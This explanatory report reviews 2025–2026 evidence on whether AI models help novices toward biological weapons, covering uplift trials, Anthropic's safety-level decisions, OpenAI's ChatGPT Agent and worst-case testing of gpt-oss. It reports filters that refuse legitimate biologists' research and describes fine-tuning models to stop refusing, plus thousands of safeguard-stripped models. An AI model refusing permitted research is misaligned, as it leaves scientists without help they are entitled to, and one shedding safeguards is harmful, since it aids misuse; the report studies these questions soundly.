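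The participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Active Site told them what to achieve but not how, and they could not ask other people for help. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

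The one main outcome Hong and colleagues registered in advance was completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). The table shows that outcome, the cell-culture result, and an estimate they made afterwards by pooling all five tasks. A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

| Outcome | Internet alone | Internet and models | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
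| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The group with models did very slightly worse on the main outcome. Cell culture was the only task with fairly good evidence that models helped. People with models also finished it about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The difference was just short of statistical significance among everyone assigned to a group, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions.

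Even this result depends on statistical choices. Active Site's tests were one-sided, so they counted only gaps in the models' favour, which roughly halves the p-value. The researchers had also decided beforehand not to correct for testing four separate tasks, because they considered each a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125, which the cell-culture difference did not meet. OpenAI did correct for multiple tests in 2024 and reported no significant effect, so the two groups' headline results rest on different standards.

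The pooled estimate came from a Bayesian model, which starts from a loose assumption about the size of the effect and updates it with the data. The researchers combined the five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill, which let them use far more information than the main outcome offered. They estimated that AI models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. The two intervals in the table have the same upper limit, 2.62, by coincidence. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution, though other versions of the Bayesian model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

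The group with models also tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step than of the group without. The probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also passed the first five, so a group that starts better will tend to lead at every later step. The extra progress could still matter, because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish the task in sixteen.

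### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, far fewer than the trial's designers had expected. From pilot work, they had assumed completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the group with models, or about 14 and 31 people. At those rates, 75 people in each group would give the trial 90% power. A separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also far too high.

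When successes are this rare, one or two people can change the ratio substantially. If two more participants with models had finished, it would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. With five completions in the internet group, the group with models would have needed at least 13 for a statistically significant result.

Hong and colleagues recalculated the power using the internet group's actual success rate, 6.6%, and expressed the effect as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. The trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it would probably have reported no significant difference even if models had nearly doubled the number of novices who completed the core tasks. For an odds ratio of 3, close to what the designers had assumed, the power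 was 73%.

The null result rules out a gain anywhere near the 21.6 percentage points that the designers had hoped to detect. A rough calculation puts the largest plausible gain at about 7 points. Predictions that mid-2025 models would let a large share of beginners work through the core tasks within two months were wrong.

The trial does not rule out that the models more than doubled a small chance of success. Whether the absolute gain or the ratio matters depends on the limit a developer has set. The trial could reassure a developer that would accept any gain below 15 percentage points, but not one that had promised to act if a model doubled a novice's chances, because the main result and the pooled estimate are both consistent with a ratio of 2.6. The ratio may also be the better guide to a real attack, because the expected number of successful attacks rises in proportion to it whatever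 the starting rate. The absolute gain was bound to be small when hardly anybody finished, and it would probably grow if people had more time.

The volunteers' situation also differed from an attacker's. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project. These conditions made success easier than it would be in reality. But participants could not work in teams, study at home or continue after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case for advanced AI.

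### The same question on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a far larger effect the same month in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The researchers came mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They used eight sets of difficult biology problems solvable at a computer, and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific training answered many written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus language models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming skill usually did one coding task each, under one of the two conditions.

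The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with models outscored these experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with experts favors the novices.

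The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Participants evidently ignored or overrode good answers, or prompted the models poorly. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of its questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

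The models gave no advantage on one of the eight problem sets, a virology design task on which the internet group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the key scientific paper, and they think this made the task one of reading rather than searching for information. Some refusals by the models and a mistake in the instructions also affected that set. If Zhang and colleagues are right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding the right source, and uplift depends heavily on what material the comparison group already has.

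The study's evidence is weaker than its narrow interval suggests, because the results on written questions come from only ten people. Each of them answered many questions, which makes the estimate of their own performance more precise but adds less information about novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing language models. The models' safeguards seem to have made little difference, as 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

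Nikki Teran wrote in a 2026 summary of the new research for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that AI does not yet significantly help novices with hands-on tasks but gives substantial uplift in computational biology. This fairly describes the headline results, though many readers will take "not significantly" to mean "not much".

### Why the results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio is converted into a ratio of success rates, its interval barely overlaps with the interval for Active Site's pooled estimate.

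Some of the difference in results comes from what the trials measured. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, which a participant could copy from a model. Active Site's main outcome required three physical products that each passed a quality test, so a participant who failed at any step got no credit for earlier steps that a model had helped with. When Hong and colleagues looked at smaller steps, they found stronger evidence that models helped, which is consistent with the final outcome hiding part of the effect.

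Another explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but the novice still has to recognise them through a microscope. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

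In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers laboratory skills of very different difficulty. On their scale, manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience as a barrier, because students and hobbyists can learn basic skills. The cell-culture result supports this. Hong and colleagues had expected tacit knowledge to make the task hard, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. But Jia and colleagues also claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial offers little support for that, since 144 of 153 people did not complete its core tasks, even though Active Site had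 partly simplified them.

The models' own mistakes mattered more than the first analysis had suggested. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the start of the cloning task, where participants had to choose their materials and method. This choice takes no manual skill and is the sort of problem a language model should be good at. The trial's designers had also expected the largest gain on the cloning task, from 58.5% success to 85.5%.

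Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also ordered wrong materials and later used them, so the original count overstated how many novices had received good advice and then failed at the hands-on work. In their last attempt, 29 people used a combination that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the 56.

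The second figure probably overestimates what everyone could have done, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been the more able participants anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues give it as an upper figure. Even so, about half of the people who started the task had failed before they reached the stage that required manual skill, and the transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The failures that looked like evidence of a lasting physical barrier were therefore partly due to the limitations of mid-2025 models.

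How people used the models made this worse. The mid-2025 models were much less reliable when a question was vague or incomplete, and novices often don't know what information matters. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so telling people to rely on them more would not obviously have helped. In the computer-based study, however, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The difference makes sense if the models were usually right about the test questions and often wrong about the laboratory problem, but a novice has no good way to tell which situation applies.

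These findings affect how much weight an assessor puts on test scores. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review of hundreds of papers, focuses mostly on what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the biological tests of eight AI companies and found that the public benchmarks had rapidly saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the test to separate them. Benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skills had saturated too, and almost all of them miss many of the complications of real work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, also concluded that many of the tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative. But the recent gains they found were in difficult tasks that specialists believe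 are relevant to real risks, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the scores altogether.

In 2025, high scores on these tests were a poor predictor of success in the laboratory. The laboratory trial is a more direct measure, but it tested particular models with particular beginners, and the quality of the advice was one of the main things that held those beginners back.

### How long a result lasts

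Active Site collected its last data on 22 August 2025 and published six months later. Participants did most of the work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They had access to GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The paper cites the safety reports for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, newer models that no participant had used. By November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2.

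A finding of uplift stays relevant longer than a null result. If one model helps novices, a more capable successor will probably help them at least as much, unless its safeguards are stronger. A null result applies only to the models in the trial and weaker ones, so it becomes less relevant with each new release. This trial's null result has become dated quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that derailed participants, and they expect that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift.

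Much of the newer evidence comes from tests that don't involve novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data, including the failed experiments and ambiguous images that earlier tests tended to omit. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, though models still fell short in places. Sequitur Research, an outside firm, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 could carry out by itself, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Such tests are quick enough to inform a release, but they cannot measure uplift because they have no comparison group. Developers also run trials with people, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, though usually with far fewer participants than Active Site had.

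Automation could eventually make manual skill less important. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), Turner discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the breakdowns. Its builders did not test whether a novice could use it for anything dangerous, or how much it would help one. For now, AutoDNA is a reason to repeat the laboratory trials under new conditions, but it is not evidence of uplift.

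Repeating these trials is slow. Active Site's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to reach publication, which is longer than the interval between many model releases. Researchers can learn some of what a new trial would show by using the transcripts to compare the advice participants received in 2025 with the advice a newer model gives on the same problems. Rodriguez and colleagues did this and found that the models had improved, without having to recruit anyone. The comparison doesn't show how many of the 31 people who went wrong at the start of the cloning task would have finished it with better advice.

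## Claude Opus 4: safeguards adopted before the risk was shown

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never used before, and said it did not yet know whether the model needed them. It had to base this decision on a small trial of written plans, automated tests and specialists' opinions. Active Site's laboratory trial held its first session a month after the release, and its results were published eight months after that.

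Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main new safeguard as a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a file as large as the weights slow to steal. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, kept the lighter ASL-2 protections.

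### Ruling in and ruling out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports how the company tested both models, distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test, like the troubleshooting quiz in McCaslin and colleagues' example, gives strong evidence only when a model does badly on it. A rule-in test is hard enough that success is good evidence of danger. Rule-in tests are more difficult to run and usually require trials with people.

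Anthropic tested Opus 4 on two long virology tasks. It treated a score below 50% as ruling out the danger and a score above 80% as ruling it in. A score in between called for more tests. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The relevant threshold, called CBRN-3, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To show that a model was far enough below this threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most serious threat models and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.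 It also had to make a serious attempt to get the model's best performance without its safeguards, and to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

Under the opposite rule, a developer that ran no tests would have no evidence of danger and so no duty to act. Anthropic's rule removes that incentive to avoid testing. It also assigns the work to the developer, which is best able to do it because only the developer has the unprotected versions of the model before release. This answers part of Casper and colleagues' complaint that companies hold the evidence regulators are waiting for. The drawback is that doubt alone triggers the safeguards, and doubt can last a long time. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic anticipates "a substantial period" in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still can't rule out the danger.

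### The trial of written plans

Participants in Anthropic's uplift trial had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, recruited through two outside firms. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

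| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger.

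The small size of the groups supports that judgement. If one participant in the internet group had scored 20 to 25 points lower, the group's average would have fallen from 25% to 22.5% and the ratio would have reached 2.8. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.7 to 3.7 if the ±13 is a standard deviation, or 1.4 to 4.4 if it is a 95% margin. Either way, the trial showed that the model improved the plans but could not show that the improvement was below Anthropic's limit.

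The upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, was impossible to reach because the internet group scored 25%, and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative measure, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75. With an internet group scoring this high, the trial could rule out the danger or leave the question open, but it could not show that the danger existed.

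The choice of baseline mattered too. Anthropic measures uplift against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2023. Claude Sonnet 3.7, already public under the lighter protections, had a ratio of 1.53 in the previous round of testing. Dividing Opus 4's ratio by Sonnet 3.7's suggests that Opus 4 improved on it by a factor of only about 1.65. An assessor with a moving baseline could have called that a modest step and kept the lighter protections.

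How a better written plan affects the chance of an attack is less clear. A score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success. Every participant, with or without a model, made at least one critical error, so by a strict count no group produced a workable plan. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a weak stand-in for a real attack, but kept a similar limit to be cautious. Opus 4 was later among the models available to volunteers in Active Site's trial, and very few of them finished the core tasks.

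The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's specialists spent three days trying to get dangerous help from Opus 4. They reported that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. The threshold for concern was 27. Anthropic considered the grading of that test unreliable.

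This evidence only weakly supports the claim that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, but it better supports the claim that nobody could yet rule that out, which was all the policy required. Anthropic applied the same standard less strictly to Sonnet 4, which scored 55% and 63.5% on the two long virology tasks, when scores below 50% would have ruled the danger out. The company relied instead on Sonnet 4's lower ratio in the uplift trial and on Deloitte's opinion that the model performed much like Sonnet 3.7. That decision may well have been right, but it shows that applying this seemingly mechanical rule takes a lot of judgement.

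Anthropic's trial did have a comparison group. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT Agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision with a different kind of evidence. ChatGPT Agent can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. A model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this.

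OpenAI did have comparisons with its earlier models and the views of specialists. SecureBio picked ten very hard biology questions that require searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four of them, while o3 averaged 1.5. But the agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. Seven biosecurity experts, who each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards, thought it could help graduate students and researchers a great deal. They expected it to help beginners less, because beginners would still need laboratory skills. They also found mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's time and thousands of dollars. None of these tests compared novices with and without the agent.

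OpenAI wrote that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that recent gains that might each look minor could together carry a model over the threshold. As a hypothetical example, four releases that each multiplied uplift by 1.3 would together multiply it by almost 2.9, though none would stand out next to the one before. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor might never act. The argument depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is, and OpenAI had no direct measurement of that.

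Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company could not say for sure that the model would help a novice (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI used the same wording about the lack of definitive evidence for its next major model, GPT-5. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* recommends the decision as an example for other developers.

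### From Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic described the protections for Opus 4 as provisional and said it might remove them if further tests put the model below the threshold. By April 2026 the protections had become routine. In February 2026, Anthropic had adopted a new version of its policy that replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold called CB-1. CB-1 still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds but covers only chemical and biological weapons, and only those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

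Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy, and Anthropic kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a new virology uplift trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

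The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Protocols written with Mythos Preview were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than those using its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which could explain the gap, but with groups of about ten, so could chance.

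Anthropic had set a threshold for a notable result on each test. The table compares those thresholds with the results of the tests most relevant to known biological weapons.

| Evidence | Notable if | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' median rating of uplift, from 0 to 4 | 2 or more | 2 |
| Average critical failures in the protocol trial, out of 18 | below 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
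| Virology questions with images | at least 0.221, the expert average | 0.574 |

The protocol trial is the only one of these with human participants and a comparison group, and the model fell well short of the threshold. If biologists with doctorates could not write a complete protocol with its help, people with undergraduate degrees presumably could not either. The other results suggest greater danger. Mythos Preview scored above 0.80 on both long virology tasks, the same threshold Anthropic used in 2025 to conclude that the danger was present.

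Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" about whether the model had crossed CB-1. It applied classifiers and access controls anyway, as it did for other models that could give specific, useful information about such weapons. It judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". The new policy also put less emphasis on ruling dangers in or out. Once the company has safeguards it considers sufficient, it may spend less effort establishing whether a model has crossed a threshold.

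The case that was doubtful in 2025 thus became accepted without anyone resolving the doubt. That is sensible for a model that Anthropic hosts itself, because the classifiers already exist and extending them to another model costs much less than a trial large enough to answer the question. But the answer would still be useful to others, such as a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of an equally capable model. That developer cannot rely on Anthropic's classifiers and learns little from a finding that the threshold question no longer matters much.

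### A pause because the filters were not good enough

Anthropic went further in November 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep pace with development. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted that delay.

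In 2025, Anthropic was unsure what Opus 4 could do, so it released the model with stronger filters. It has now withheld models because it doubted the filters themselves. Under its 2025 policy, the company already had to restrict a model if it could not show that the required safeguards were adequate. Withholding a model has a greater downside than filtering, because a filter blocks some requests from some users, while a pause keeps the whole model from the public, including the large majority who would never misuse it.

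### The cost to researchers and the self-set trigger

Filters also hinder legitimate users, mainly biologists. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent never to give detailed, practical help on dual-use topics, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons. Some research on vaccines and treatments falls into that category, so the model withholds help from legitimate scientists by design. OpenAI's monitor also makes mistakes. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, about 35% of those it flagged as dangerous were harmless, and it missed about 16% of the dangerous ones. Neither figure describes ordinary use, but OpenAI accepted that its system would sometimes block safe requests.

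Both companies reply that they can make exceptions. OpenAI said it was building a programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifiers after checking that they are legitimate and secure. It offers these exemptions to organisations it already has a relationship with, so they help a large institute more than a student or a small laboratory. A safeguard on a hosted model can be removed, so a mistaken one need not do lasting damage. That defence is weaker when a provisional safeguard becomes permanent and nobody is still checking whether it was necessary.

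The other objection is that a developer can loosen a trigger it sets for itself. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum when Opus 4 launched, pointed out that policies like Anthropic's were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote the threshold and chose the limit of 2.8, and a new version of its policy took effect the same month as the release. Its chief executive and another company officer made the final decision. In 2026 Anthropic conceded that a very literal reading of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, would already cover Mythos Preview, and said it would probably rewrite the policy to match what it had meant.

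In Anthropic's defence, it used its discretion to be stricter with Opus 4 than its own threshold required. It also published the scores and the limits, so outsiders can see that Opus 4 was below the threshold and that Anthropic interpreted Sonnet 4's results more leniently. But the discretion that let the company treat 2.53 as too close to 2.8 would also let it treat 2.9 as close enough. Publication has limits too. A review of OpenAI's release, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that the company's security standard was too vague for outsiders to check whether it had been met. Caution doesn't always hurt a company, either, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the November pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

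Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei's essay calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The essay also calls for evaluators inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators. They could have questioned the interpretation of Sonnet 4's scores before its release. But if the law let each company set its own thresholds, outside testers could only check whether it had stayed within them.

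## gpt-oss and GLM-5.3: evidence for releases that cannot be recalled

Anthropic can adjust the filters on the models it hosts, or withdraw a model altogether. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, and warned in the model card that it could do neither after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that developers also cannot make sure every copy of an open-weight model gets a safety update.

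An assessor therefore has to test the most dangerous version that others could make from the weights. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* found about 7,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that users had deliberately trained to have no safeguards.

### Why publishing needs stronger evidence than hosting

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits worth 2 units a month for three years. If it turns out to be dangerous, it also does 10 units of harm a month, and this becomes obvious after three months. A company that hosts the model can then shut it down, so a dangerous model does a net 24 units of damage, while a safe one brings 72 units of benefit. Hosting is worthwhile on average if the chance of danger is below 75%. A company that publishes the weights can't withdraw them after three months. The benefits are still 72 units, but a dangerous model does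 360 units of harm, so publishing is worthwhile on average only if the chance of danger is below 20%. At a 40% chance of danger, the same evidence would justify hosting the model but not publishing it.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It recommends that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed, and it warns against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry statement on the website of NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, argues that closed models are not inherently safe either. It says open weights let many more people find weaknesses and allow for protections tied to what is "real and demonstrated". Tying protections to demonstrated risks works when someone can patch the flaw, but in the example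 above, the harm is demonstrated after three months and continues for the other 33.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could modify a model of this quality but not build one from scratch. They then modified the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's most effective training methods. They trained one version to stop refusing dangerous requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or in cyber tasks. Other developers had usually reported only how often their released model refused dangerous requests.

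For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. They ran four tests of their own and four more with SecureBio. For cyber tasks, they compared the results only with o3.

| Worst-case gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
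| o3 (closed) | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the other three; about equal on average on SecureBio's | No better on any test |
| Open-weight models | Level or slightly ahead on three of OpenAI's tests, clearly ahead on the fourth; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's | No comparison |

The modified model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In the cyber tests, the extra training helped very little. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level security puzzles. Needing that many tries would probably deter someone who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system, but a well-funded attacker searching public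 code for flaws could make that many.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but did "not substantially advance the frontier". They wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release it.

The case for release was that the modified model was no more capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, and little better than the open models people could already download. The second point is the marginal-risk argument. OpenAI said it gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little about the model after publication. That makes some sense, because nobody can recall DeepSeek R1 either, so a baseline of open models will not fall, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model or add stronger filters.

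Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no special training, so they probably overestimated the lead of gpt-oss, which favors OpenAI's conclusion that it was little better than existing open models. But they also judged the models only by test scores, while acknowledging that models might differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to modify or run. A model that only matches its rivals but runs on cheaper hardware would still give more people the same ability. OpenAI's conclusion also rests on biology alone, because the comparison had no open-model baseline for cyber tasks.

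### How close o3 was to the limit

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before OpenAI released gpt-oss. It noted that o3 was close to the High threshold for biology. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that METR discussed, all except ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in protocols. METR therefore thought that ProtocolQA might largely decide whether a model counted as High, and it asked for extra checks. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

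METR also asked what results would earn a model a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not disclose them or explain its reasoning for them. Outsiders can therefore see that the modified gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3 or somewhat less so, but not how far either model was from a High rating.

Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence and described its previous models as on the cusp of High. The two decisions are consistent, since gpt-oss was less capable than ChatGPT Agent. But if a release that can't be recalled needs a wider margin of safety, being "below o3" provided only a thin margin.

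METR's review was real outside scrutiny, but within narrow limits. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and companies that might accidentally increase the model's dangerous abilities. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI had to approve the text. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but did not change its conclusions.

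### A baseline that depends on the date

Two of the three open models in the comparison, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished its tests, so SecureBio could compare gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's own tests included both newer models, and the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. If OpenAI had made its decision a few weeks earlier, it could not have cited that match, even though gpt-oss and its potential attackers would have been the same.

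In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this a moving target, tied to a company's internal framework and free of external oversight. The point about oversight is a little unfair given METR's review, but METR could not stop the release and no outside body had set the limit. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests. Those models then became part of the baseline for other developers. A developer that skips worst-case testing can therefore make the next release look less risky, even if the next developer tests carefully.

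In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argued that developers had designed most existing tests for closed models, so the tests leave out risks specific to open ones. They proposed four standards for open-weight models, PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four, and most met none. A claim that a model is "no worse than existing open models" therefore often compares it with models whose worst-case abilities nobody has published, although this doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous.

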